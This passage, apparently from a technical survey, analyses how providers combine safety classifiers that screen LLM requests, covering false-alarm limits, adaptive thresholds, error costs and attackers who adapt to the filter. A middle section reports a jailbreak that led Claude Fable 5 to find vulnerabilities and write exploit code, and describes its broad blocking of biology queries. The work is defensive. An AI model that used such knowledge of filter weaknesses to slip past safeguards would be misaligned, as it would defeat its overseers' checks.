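A provider may want to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate, such as the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues used to set thresholds. Even a 1% rate can create a lot of work. In an email-filtering example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), it sends 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day. The exponential weights algorithm cannot enforce such a limit because it adds misses and false alarms into a single loss.

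A combiner can hold the long-run false alarm rate close to a chosen limit no matter what requests arrive. But it cannot also guarantee that it will catch as many attacks as the best mix of classifiers that would have stayed within that limit.

### When traffic stays the same

If future traffic resembles past traffic, the provider can set a threshold once. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this using n conversations known to be safe. The chosen threshold is the most sensitive one for which (k+1)/(n+1) is within the limit, where k is the number of false alarms it raises on those conversations. With a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 safe conversations, the threshold can raise at most nine false alarms. At the same limit with fewer than 999 conversations, even a threshold that raises no false alarms does not qualify.

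False alarms stayed within the limit in tests on harmful conversations, but the limit is no longer guaranteed once the traffic drifts. The catch rate was close to 100% for a classifier trained on the same kind of data, but below 80% for Llama Guard on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming.

### Why the best allowed mix is out of reach

Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2010), in *Online Classification with Specificity Constraints*, pose the problem for a panel of given classifiers and an arbitrary sequence of requests. With γ for the limit, their goal has two parts:

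1. In the long run, the false alarm rate is at most γ.
2. The catch rate is at least that of the best fixed mix of classifiers that would have stayed within γ, chosen in hindsight.

A fixed mix follows each classifier with a constant probability. No algorithm can stay under the false-alarm limit and also match the best fixed mix that stays under it on every sequence, because a classifier can be over the limit now and still end up within it overall.

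Suppose the limit is 1%, classifier A catches every attack, and classifier B blocks nothing. A raises false alarms on 2% of the first 5,000 benign requests. To be within the limit at that point, the combiner can follow A only half the time, so it misses about half of the attacks so far. If A then raises no false alarms on the next 5,000 benign requests, A's false alarm rate over the whole run is exactly 1%. The combiner could have followed A throughout and caught every attack within the limit, but it caught only about three quarters of them.

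*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that an opponent can repeat this trap forever, so the average loss never shrinks to zero. In the paper's game, a decision maker chooses a bold or a cautious action while the opponent chooses an easy or a hard round. The decision maker wants a high average reward, but the average penalty must not stay above zero.

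| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

In a filter, being bold would mean following the classifier that catches more attacks, and a positive cost would mean a false alarm rate above the limit. The opponent alternates between two steps:

1. Play hard rounds until the decision maker has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far.
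2. Play the same number of easy rounds.

If the decision maker is always bolder than that, the first step never ends, and the average cost ends up at 0.5 or more. Otherwise, at the end of each cycle, half of all rounds so far have been hard. Always being bold would then have met the limit and earned 1 per round. The decision maker has been bold in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. If a cycle ends at round 10,000, the regret is at least 1,250, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

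Mannor and colleagues also find the best average reward an algorithm can guarantee in such games. In this game, it is 1 minus the share of hard rounds, or 0.5 when half the rounds are hard.

The trap depends on the order of the rounds. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) shows that if the same rounds arrive in random order, an algorithm can do about as well as it would on data from a stable source. New attacks often arrive in bursts, so a provider can't rely on the order being random.

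### Constrained Regret Matching

Bernstein and colleagues keep the limit but relax the second part of the goal. They compare the combiner with β*, the best catch rate of any classifier when there is no limit, and let it fall short by an amount α (unrelated to the sharing rate in Fixed Share). The smallest α that always works is the largest possible gap between β* and β*_γ, the best catch rate of a mix that stays within the limit:

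α* = max (β* − β*_γ)

The maximum is over every possible distribution of requests and classifier outputs. For any α of at least α*, their algorithm, Constrained Regret Matching, achieves a long-run catch rate of at least β* − α while meeting the limit. In each round it does the following:

1. For each classifier, work out by how much its catch rate so far exceeds the combiner's, and subtract α.
2. Give each classifier a probability in proportion to this number, or zero if the number is negative.
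3. If the combiner's false alarm rate is above γ, shift as little probability as possible to reach a mix that would stay within γ on any benign request.
4. Draw one classifier at random and follow it.

The third step is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. It requires at least one classifier whose chance of blocking is below γ on every benign request. A classifier with an ordinary threshold doesn't qualify, because its chance of blocking is 100% on any benign request it flags. The provider can add an artificial classifier that almost never blocks, but this may increase α*. Bernstein and colleagues note that the result extends to classifiers whose average false alarm rate stays below a known ceiling over every sufficiently long period.

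With two classifiers, α* has a simple formula. Suppose the first has a false alarm ceiling γ₁ above the limit, while the second has a ceiling γ₂ below it and always catches at least a share λ of attacks. The combiner never follows the first with probability above (γ − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂), and

α* = (1 − λ)(γ₁ − γ)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

Bernstein and colleagues simulated this case with γ = 0.3, γ₁ = 0.4, γ₂ = 0.2 and λ = 0.7. The combiner can then follow the first classifier at most half the time. If that classifier catches everything and the second catches 70%, an even mix catches 85%, which gives α* = 0.15.

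Bernstein and colleagues compared their algorithm, Constrained Regret Matching, with ordinary regret minimisation that subtracts a penalty w for each false alarm. The simulation alternated between periods in which both classifiers met the false-alarm limit and periods in which the first caught every attack but exceeded the limit. With w = 1.1, the ordinary method caught more attacks than Constrained Regret Matching but was over the limit most of the time. With w = 1.4, it always met the limit but caught fewer attacks. With values in between, it came close to the limit and usually caught fewer attacks too.

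The data were synthetic. The 30% limit is also far higher than a safety filter could use, and the guarantee is much weaker at realistic limits. With γ = 0.1%, γ₁ = 1%, γ₂ = 0.05% and λ = 0.7, the combiner can follow the first classifier only about 5% of the time, and α* is 0.28. If the first classifier catches everything, the guaranteed catch rate is 71.6%, only slightly above the 70% from always using the second classifier.

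### Comparing only with classifiers that always obey the limit

Most later work uses an easier benchmark. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) reports that the standard comparison is now with actions that satisfy the limit in every round. The paper's simplest method drops an action the first time it breaks the limit, so each action breaks it at most once. Regret over T rounds stays of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

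If a filter treats each request as a round, this would drop a classifier at its first false alarm. A second version drops a classifier only once its accumulated overrun passes a threshold. It competes with classifiers whose expected false alarm rate is within the limit in every round, but the overrun can grow roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a million benign requests, a 0.1% limit allows 1,000 false alarms. √T is also 1,000, so the bound permits about twice the limit even without its constant factors.

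*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a benchmark between the two extremes that must stay within budget over every window of a chosen length. If a provider chose a week, a classifier could briefly exceed the limit and still qualify as a benchmark, as long as it stayed within budget over every week.

The limit is also easier to meet if the data follow a fixed statistical model and the system can check the true label when it chooses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* studies medical screening, where a clinic can either test a patient or predict the result. Its method keeps the error rate below a limit with high probability and, over T patients, needs only about √T more tests than a clinic that knew the model in advance. A filter could similarly send uncertain requests to a slower check, but attackers' requests are unlikely to follow a fixed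 model.

### Putting a price on false alarms

A simpler option is to give each false alarm a fixed loss, such as the 0.1 used earlier. This restores the ordinary regret bound, but the false alarm rate then depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose A catches every attack and blocks 2% of benign requests, while B catches half of the attacks and blocks 0.1% of benign requests. A missed attack adds 1 to the loss and a false alarm adds 0.1. Over 10,000 benign requests and 20 attacks, A's total loss is 20 and B's is 11, so the combiner gives B more weight. With 100 attacks, A's loss is still 20 but B's is 51. The combiner then shifts its weight to A, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. That may be the right decision if the loss values are well chosen, but it would violate a 1% limit on false alarms.

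The provider could instead adjust the penalty for false alarms until the false-alarm rate meets the limit. *A Neural Network Approach for Online Nonlinear Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2020) trains a single classifier this way, changing the penalties for the two kinds of error as data arrive. Regret is harder to interpret when the penalty keeps changing.

### Steering the threshold

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, control the error rate directly. Their method, ACI, makes predictions more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a success. For a filter that blocks scores above a threshold θ, the update after each benign request is

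θ(t+1) = θ(t) + δ(e(t) − γ)

where e(t) is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and δ is the step size. (The original adjusts a target error level instead of the threshold, with a bound of the same form.) With γ = 1% and δ = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and each benign request that passes lowers it by 0.0005.

The proof is short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 blocks nothing and must fall, and a threshold below 0 blocks everything and must rise. The threshold therefore stays between −δ and 1 + δ. Its net change is δ times the difference between the number of false alarms and the target, γT. If the threshold starts between 0 and 1, that difference is at most (1 + δ)/δ, which is 21 for δ = 0.05. Over 10,000 benign requests, a 1% target therefore gives between 79 and 121 false alarms, whatever the requests are.

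This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any attacks. If a wave of unusual but benign requests pushes the threshold to 1, the filter also lets every attack through.

The bound doesn't depend on how the combiner computes its score, so exponential weights can set the score while this update sets the threshold. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) likewise proves that weighting the calibration examples, as Leong did for safety classifiers, leaves the long-run guarantee unchanged.

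The update also needs few human labels. When attacks are rare, the provider can treat every allowed request as benign and review only the blocked ones.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock market volatility with a 10% target error rate. Over two-year windows, its error rate differed from the target by no more than chance would explain. The error rate of a version that didn't adapt differed much more, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis.

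A low-regret algorithm does not necessarily control the error rate. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example that applies directly to false alarms. Suppose benign requests alternate between scores of 0.5 and 1, the target false-alarm rate is 50%, and the algorithm's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The loss is the distance between score and threshold. The algorithm's threshold is always 0.1 from the score, while the best fixed threshold, 0.75, is always 0.25 away. The algorithm therefore has a lower loss than any fixed threshold, but it blocks every benign request instead of half of them.

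As with the learning rate, small steps adapt slowly after a large shift, and large steps cause instability (*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, 2026). Some later methods combine several step sizes or shrink the steps over time.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows how tightly false alarms can be limited before the limit does harm. If every benign request has exactly a 1% chance of a false alarm, the count over 10,000 such requests averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. To hold the count much closer to 100 than that, a filter has to compensate for chance, becoming too lenient after a run with many false alarms and too strict after a run with few.

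Gui and colleagues prove that when traffic is stable, a limit that lets the false-alarm count stray by order √T need not make the rate less accurate, in order of magnitude, from one request to the next. Tighter limits necessarily reduce this accuracy. Their method uses an ordinary threshold calibrated on past data and overrides it only when the count would otherwise leave the allowed range. A provider that expects long stable periods would do better with this method than with constant corrections.

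### Bad weeks and badly served groups

A filter can meet a false-alarm limit on average over many weeks and still far exceed it in one of them. Suppose each of ten weeks brings 1,000 benign requests. If the filter blocks 0.5% of them in nine weeks and 5.5% in the other, it raises 100 false alarms in total, which is exactly 1% of the 10,000 requests.

With ACI, the step size δ limits the number of false alarms in any week. The threshold can rise by at most 1 + 2δ over any stretch, so the number of false alarms in that stretch can exceed the target by at most (1 + 2δ)/δ. For 1,000 benign requests and a 1% target, δ = 0.05 allows at most 32 false alarms, or 3.2%. With δ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the limit is 212, or 21.2%, so the 5.5% week would be within it. For algorithms that minimise regret under constraints, *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term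 Constraints* (2025) extends the regret guarantees to every time interval.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 500 of 10,000 benign requests come from biologists, and the filter blocks 60 of these and 40 of the other 9,500. The false-alarm rate is 1% overall, but 12% for the biologists and about 0.4% for everyone else.

Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to groups by keeping one adjustable number for each group. A request's threshold is the sum of the numbers for its groups, and the method uses the request's label to update only those numbers. If the groups don't overlap, each has its own threshold and its own bound. With δ = 0.05 and a 1% target, the filter would block at most 26 of the biologists' 500 requests, or 5.2%. If the groups overlap, the proven bound on the error in each group's count grows as √T, though the error stayed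 much smaller in experiments.

These bounds become looser as groups get smaller. If the provider also gave the biologists a separate threshold for each of ten languages, a language with 50 requests could have up to 21 false alarms, or 42%, and still be within its bound.

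## What if the costs of errors change?

A provider that sets no fixed limit on false alarms has to decide how many it would accept to prevent one miss. That number can change within days, even if the classifiers and the requests stay the same. A combiner can adjust at once if it knows the new number before it decides. Its guarantees weaken if it learns the number late, and they fail if a single miss can count for more than all earlier errors combined.

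### Two prices and a break-even point

Write c_M for the price of a miss and c_F for the price of a false alarm. A classifier's cost-weighted loss in one round is c_M if it allows a harmful request, c_F if it blocks a benign one, and 0 otherwise. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per request when a share π of requests is harmful:

cost = π × miss rate × c_M + (1 − π) × false alarm rate × c_F

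Only the ratio of the two error costs affects which classifier has the lower total loss, so we can set c_F = 1 and measure loss in units of one false alarm.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Classifier A raises false alarms on 0.1% of benign requests and misses 20% of attacks. Classifier B raises false alarms on 2% and misses 2%. The table shows their average costs over 10,000 requests.

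| | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 50 | 105 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **110** | **220** | 410 | 2,010 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | 210 | 221 | **240** | **400** |
| Allow everything | 0 | 10 | 500 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Using B instead of A adds about 190 false alarms and prevents 1.8 misses, so A has the lower total loss as long as a miss counts for less than about 105 false alarms. If that weight rises from 50 to 200, B becomes the better choice, although neither classifier has changed. The break-even weight would fall to about 10 if one request in 100 were an attack.

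Some classifiers are never the best choice, whatever the errors cost. Suppose C raises false alarms on 1% of benign requests and misses 12% of attacks. A random mix that follows B 47% of the time and A otherwise has the same false alarm rate but misses only 11.5% of attacks. Provost and Fawcett plot every classifier's catch rate against its false alarm rate and keep only the classifiers on the upper boundary of the smallest convex shape around the points. When the costs change, the provider only has to compare these.

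How much worse a miss is than a false alarm also determines how suspicious a request must be before it is worth blocking. If the request is harmful with probability p, blocking has the lower expected loss when p × c_M exceeds (1 − p) × c_F. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any request with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.1%, so nearly all the requests just above it are benign.

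### How the prices changed for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with the deliberately wide safety margin described earlier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a less capable model. According to Anthropic, the release version blocked almost all biology queries because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

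On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

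The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the direct harm from missing this technique was small. The miss mattered mainly because it led to 18 days without the product. A provider that weights misses only by the harm they do to outsiders would have given this one far too little weight.

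The biology update of August 7 introduced a more accurate, retrained classifier, and biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update did not change how serious each kind of error was, and Anthropic still considered misuse potentially catastrophic.

A false alarm also does less harm if the system falls back to another model instead of refusing outright, since the user still gets an answer. The fallback was Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August. A better fallback further reduces the harm of a false alarm, which changes the ranking in the same way as increasing the harm of a miss.

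### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, developed with partner companies, that could help a provider set these prices. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
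- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Each severity level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, missing a critical jailbreak would cost 125 times as much as missing a low-severity one. But the scale applies to jailbreak techniques, not individual requests, so a provider would still have to decide what cost to assign to a single missed request.

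Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, which makes it CJS-0 whatever its other scores. A miss can also become more serious overnight, because a technique gets the full score for discoverability once it is public.

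The definition of a miss can change too. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but it considers easier searches low-risk. As other models improve, the correct label for the same request may change from harmful to benign.

### When the combiner knows the price in advance

The ordinary regret bound still holds when the costs of errors change, because it applies to any sequence of losses within a fixed range. But the best single classifier can be a poor benchmark, as it can when accuracy changes. Suppose a miss costs 50 for the first 5,000 requests and 200 for the rest. The average cost is 260 for A and 225 for B, but 175 if we switch from A to B when the cost of a miss changes.

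A combiner that simply adds up past losses will also be slow to switch. After 10,000 requests at an error cost of 50, A's total loss is about 100 lower than B's. If the error cost then rises to 200, B gains about 170 on A per 10,000 requests, so it needs roughly 5,900 more requests to catch up.

The provider can avoid this delay by storing each classifier's misses Mᵢ and false alarms Fᵢ separately. The combiner then computes the weights from the current prices:

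wᵢ = exp(−η (c_M Mᵢ + c_F Fᵢ))

If the pool contains only classifiers A and B, and η = 0.02 per false alarm, A has 88% of the weight under the old error penalties. Recalculating the losses on the same 10,000 labels with the new penalties raises B's weight to 97% before another request arrives.

The earlier proof still applies to the T requests that follow, with the repriced weights as the starting weights. If we scale the losses so that the largest price is 1, the regret over those requests is at most

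(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + D

where D is how far the comparison classifier trails the leader in the repriced totals. For the leader itself, D is zero, so the bound is as good as after a fresh start. The bound doesn't cover decisions made before the change, since repricing can't undo them.

Restarting with equal weights removes D but discards the old labels. With one announced change halfway through the running case, starting afresh in each half gives a total bound of 118 times the largest error cost, compared with 255 for Fixed Share, which doesn't use the announced time of the change. Repricing is better if the classifiers' accuracy has stayed the same, because the old labels are then still informative.

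A provider that uses the severity scale would need a separate count of misses for each level. If reviewers regrade a technique, the combiner has to move past misses on that technique to another level, so the provider also has to record which technique each request used. Fixed Share needs the full record of errors because its weights depend on the order of the errors, but replaying 10,000 rounds for four classifiers takes very little computation.

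A provider may also serve several products with different error costs. It could publish one probability of harm for each request and let each product apply its own cutoff. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts tuned for a single measure, such as squared error, can have high regret under other error costs. It gives an algorithm whose expected regret grows only as √T for all bounded pairs of error costs simultaneously. A follow-up, *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), examines whether one forecaster could also achieve the lower regret rates possible for some losses.

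These results compare performance with the best constant forecast, not the best classifier. In the example, the best constant forecast is 0.1%. At a price of 200, that forecast means allowing everything, which costs 2,000, while B costs 240. The guarantee is therefore too weak to replace the combiner's.

### When the price arrives late

A reviewer may label a request as harmful the day it arrives but need another week to judge how serious it was, and so how much an error would cost. The delay result of Joulani and colleagues covers this case if each copy of the combiner waits for the cost as well as the label. With 10,000 labels spread over two months, a week's delay leaves about 1,150 costs outstanding. The regret bound rises from 83 times the largest cost to about 2,820 times.

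The provider can instead use a provisional price and correct the stored counts later. Compared with using the true price from the start, a wrong guess raises the regret bound by at most the size of the error for each harmful request that arrives before the correction. If the guess is 50, the true price is 200 and ten attacks arrive before the correction, the bound rises by at most 1,500. The actual increase in loss is often much smaller. In the example, following A instead of B for those 10,000 requests adds about 170 to the loss.

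Provisional penalties for classifier errors based on the draft severity scale would tend to be too low, because reviewers can raise a jailbreak's initial level but not lower it. The provider could add a margin to compensate.

### When prices move arbitrarily

Suppose the cost of a miss switches unpredictably between 50 and 200, and the combiner learns the cost for each request only after deciding. A averages 0.011 per request when a miss costs 50, and B averages 0.024 when it costs 200, so a combiner that knew each cost in advance would average about 0.0175. Without that knowledge, its best option with these two classifiers is to use B throughout, which averages 0.0225. The difference adds up to 50 over 10,000 requests and 500 over 100,000. This regret grows linearly, so the extra cost per request never shrinks.

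If the combiner received each error penalty before deciding, it could choose the classifier with the lower penalty every time, however often the penalty jumped. A provider that sets its own penalties should therefore give them to the combiner before they take effect.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, measure how much change a learner can tolerate. For a filter, the change from one request to the next is the largest change in any classifier's expected loss, and the variation budget V is an upper limit on the sum of these changes over the whole run. One large jump can use as much of the budget as many small steps.

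The comparison is with the best choice in every single round. Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to T, every algorithm has linear regret in the worst case. If V grows more slowly than T, regret per round can shrink to zero. Their method restarts an ordinary algorithm every Δ rounds. With exponential weights, the regret is at most

⌈T/Δ⌉ × √(Δ ln K / 2) + 2ΔV

The first term is the loss from relearning after each restart, and the second is the loss from using old information between restarts. The next table gives the best Δ for four classifiers and 10,000 requests, with the largest error cost scaled to 1.

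| Variation budget V | Requests between restarts | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 980 |
| 10 | 35 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 8 | 4,540 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9,890 |

The last bound is almost useless because the regret can't exceed 10,000. If V stays at 1% of T, the bound stays at about 45% of the largest possible loss, however long the filter runs.

The bound grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3). Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) note in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that this rate can't be improved in general, even when the learner sees every expert's loss. They also show that a few abrupt changes can be easier to handle than slow drift. If both the number of changes and the total random variation in the losses stay constant, regret can stay constant too. With a constant drift budget instead, regret still grows as T^(1/3). Fable 5's safeguards changed only a few times in two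 months, so a bound based on the number of changes suits that history better than one based on a drift budget.

A variation budget can also exaggerate the problem. If every classifier misses a new attack and the penalty for missing it doubles, all the losses rise together and the ranking stays the same, yet V increases. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) avoids this by measuring changes in how far each option falls short of the best one.

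### When one miss costs 1,000 false alarms

The regret bound is proportional to the largest possible loss in a round. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the bound in the running example rises from 83 to about 83,000 false alarms, or 83 misses. The example has only ten attacks in 10,000 requests, so a combiner could miss all of them and still be well within the bound.

The learning rate has to change too. The worst-case formula divides it by 1,000, to 0.000033, so 30 extra false alarms lower a classifier's weight by only 0.1%. If the provider keeps the old rate of 0.033 per false alarm, a single miss divides a classifier's weight by about 300 trillion, so one wrong label could effectively remove a good classifier from the pool.

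The small-loss bound is much more useful here. For losses up to c, it is √(2cL ln K) + c ln K. If L is B's average loss of 400, the bound is about 2,440, which equals the loss from 2.4 misses. But to set the learning rate, the provider has to know c and estimate L in advance.

AdaHedge removes the need for both. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, start from the part of the proof where Hoeffding's lemma allows η/8 per round for overreaction. AdaHedge instead measures the amount that actually occurs:

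δₜ = h(t) + (1/η) ln Σᵢ pᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t))

It adds up these amounts and sets the next learning rate to ln K divided by the total. The weights are then the same whether the provider measures losses in false alarms, misses or dollars. Adding the same amount to every classifier's loss in a round doesn't change them either.

Suppose four classifiers have equal weights, the total so far is 10, and the learning rate η is therefore 0.139. Three then miss an attack that costs 1,000. The total rises to 750 and η falls to 0.0018. The classifier that caught the attack now has 68% of the weight, but would have had practically all of it at the old learning rate.

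The drawback is that the learning rate never rises again. After that one miss, a classifier must raise about 540 extra false alarms before its weight is divided by 2.7. De Rooij and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a difficult start leaves AdaHedge with too low a learning rate on easy data later. Their FlipFlop algorithm addresses this by alternating between AdaHedge and following the classifier with the lowest total loss.

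AdaHedge's regret bound still grows with the largest difference between two classifiers' losses in one round. With a difference of 1,000 and L = 400, the bound is about 10,900, or nearly 11 misses. This is much lower than 83, but still more than the number of attacks.

### One catastrophic miss

Giving misses more weight doesn't reduce the number of misses the worst-case guarantee allows. If one miss counts as much as a million false alarms, the bound becomes 83 million, which still allows 83 misses. Dividing the bound by the number of requests gives an average that shrinks as the filter runs longer, but one catastrophe does the same damage however many harmless requests the filter handles.

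V'yugin (2010) proves in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses* that no algorithm can guarantee low regret relative to total losses if losses have no upper limit. In each round, an opponent penalizes whichever of two experts the algorithm is more likely to follow, with a loss far larger than all previous losses combined. If each loss is 40 times the total so far, the algorithm's expected regret is always at least 46% of total losses. V'yugin also gives an algorithm whose regret becomes negligible relative to total losses, but only if each new loss becomes small compared with the total before it.

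Even a combiner with good weights can let a catastrophic request through. If it picks one classifier at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and the classifiers that flag the request hold 97% of the weight, it allows the request 3% of the time.

For the most dangerous categories, a provider can instead skip reweighting and block every request that any classifier flags, no matter how many false alarms that classifier has raised. Anthropic's original block on almost all biology queries was stricter, because it also applied to requests that were almost certainly benign.

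## Do the bounds hold against an attacker who adapts?

The bounds hold against an attacker who adapts, as long as every request gets a correct label. But regret compares the combiner with the best single classifier only on requests that attackers chose in response to the combiner, so low regret no longer shows that the provider chose well.

### Why the bound survives

An oblivious opponent fixes every request before the first round. Weather forecasting is a common example, since forecasts don't affect the weather. An adaptive opponent chooses each request after observing the combiner's earlier decisions.

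The proof of the bound works whether or not the attacker adapts, because its limit on each round holds for any losses between 0 and 1. The attacker can even know the current shares and send the worst possible request for them, but must not know which classifier the combiner will draw in the current round.

The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves that the bound holds against an adaptive attacker for any combiner whose shares depend only on past losses, and not on its own past draws. It also proves that, with probability 1 − δ, bad luck in the draws adds at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) errors to the bound. Over 10,000 requests, luck adds at most 122 errors with 95% probability, in which case the combiner makes at most 205 more errors than the best of four classifiers.

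### What ordinary regret leaves out

Suppose that attackers have two families of attack, and that the pool's two classifiers miss them at these rates:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 80% |
| Classifier B | 70% | 20% |

While the combiner gives A more weight, attackers send family 2. B does much better on those requests, so the weight moves to B, and the attackers switch to family 1. If they end up sending each family half the time, A and B each miss 45% of the attacks. The combiner also misses 45%, so its regret is about zero.

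If the provider had used B alone, though, attackers would have sent only family 1, and B would have missed 70% of those attacks. A alone would have missed 80%. The combiner did much better than either would have, but its regret doesn't show this.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure, policy regret, which counts how the opponent would have reacted. Write fₜ(x₁,…,xₜ) for the loss in round t if the combiner has followed experts x₁ to xₜ, and X₁, X₂ and so on for the experts it actually drew. With E for the expected value over the draws, the two measures are

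ordinary regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁,…,Xₜ)] − minᵢ E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁,…,Xₜ₋₁, i)]

policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁,…,Xₜ)] − minᵢ Σₜ fₜ(i,…,i)

Ordinary regret compares the combiner's current choice with an alternative, given the history that the combiner created. Policy regret compares the combiner with using one classifier from the start, so the whole history changes too. Over 10,000 attacks in the example, the combiner misses 4,500 and B alone would have missed 7,000, so the policy regret is −2,500.

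Policy regret can also be much higher than ordinary regret. Suppose an attacker first sends one harmful test request that classifiers A, B and C would block and D would allow. If the filter blocks it, the attacker gives up, and every classifier gets the remaining requests right. If the filter allows it, the attacker sends 9,999 more requests that all four classifiers miss.

A combiner that starts with equal shares follows D in the first round with probability 1/4, so its expected number of misses is 2,500. Its ordinary regret is at most 1, because all four classifiers have the same losses after the test. Its policy regret is 2,500, because a filter using A alone would have missed nothing.

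Arora and colleagues use an opponent like this one to prove that no algorithm can stop policy regret from growing in proportion to T. Every algorithm has some expert that it follows first with probability at least 1/K, and the opponent can punish that choice in every later round.

They also describe an opponent that copies the algorithm's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current share, much as an attacker might work hardest on the classifier with the most weight. They test this opponent on Exp3, a version of exponential weights that learns only from the loss of the option it followed. Exp3's shares become equal and its total loss grows in proportion to T, while the loss from using any single option throughout would have grown more slowly.

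### When the attacker has a short memory

Policy regret is easier to control if the opponent reacts only to recent decisions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi illustrate this with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Each player's loss is 1/3 if both cooperate and 2/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's loss is 0 and the cooperator's is 1. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting lowers a player's loss in that round by 1/3, so exponential weights learns to defect.

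If the opponent plays tit for tat, repeating whatever the player did last, exponential weights ends up losing about 2/3 per round, whereas constant cooperation would have lost 1/3. A player who tried cooperating for several rounds in a row would discover that cooperation does better.

Arora and colleagues turn the idea into a general method for opponents with a memory of m, whose behaviour depends only on the last m decisions.

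1. Draw one classifier and follow it for a block of τ requests.
2. At the end of the block, update the weights once, using that classifier's average loss over the block.
3. Draw again for the next block.

After the first m requests in a block, the attacker remembers only decisions by the current classifier. The rest of the block therefore shows how attackers behave when the provider uses that classifier alone. If the underlying algorithm has an ordinary regret of R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

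τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the regret from learning once per block, the second covers the first m requests of each block, and the third covers an incomplete final block. For Exp3, R(J) is √(7JK ln K). The next table gives the bounds for four classifiers with the best block length in each case.

| Attacker's memory, in requests | Bound for 10,000 requests | Bound for 1,000,000 requests |
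|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,980 (30%) | 64,000 (6.4%) |
| 10 | 6,450 (64%) | 138,000 (14%) |
| 100 | None below 10,000 | 298,000 (30%) |

These bounds are too loose to be much use in practice. Attackers can also save their results, so their memory may be far longer than 100 requests. Frequent retraining would effectively shorten that memory, because old results would be less informative about the current filter.

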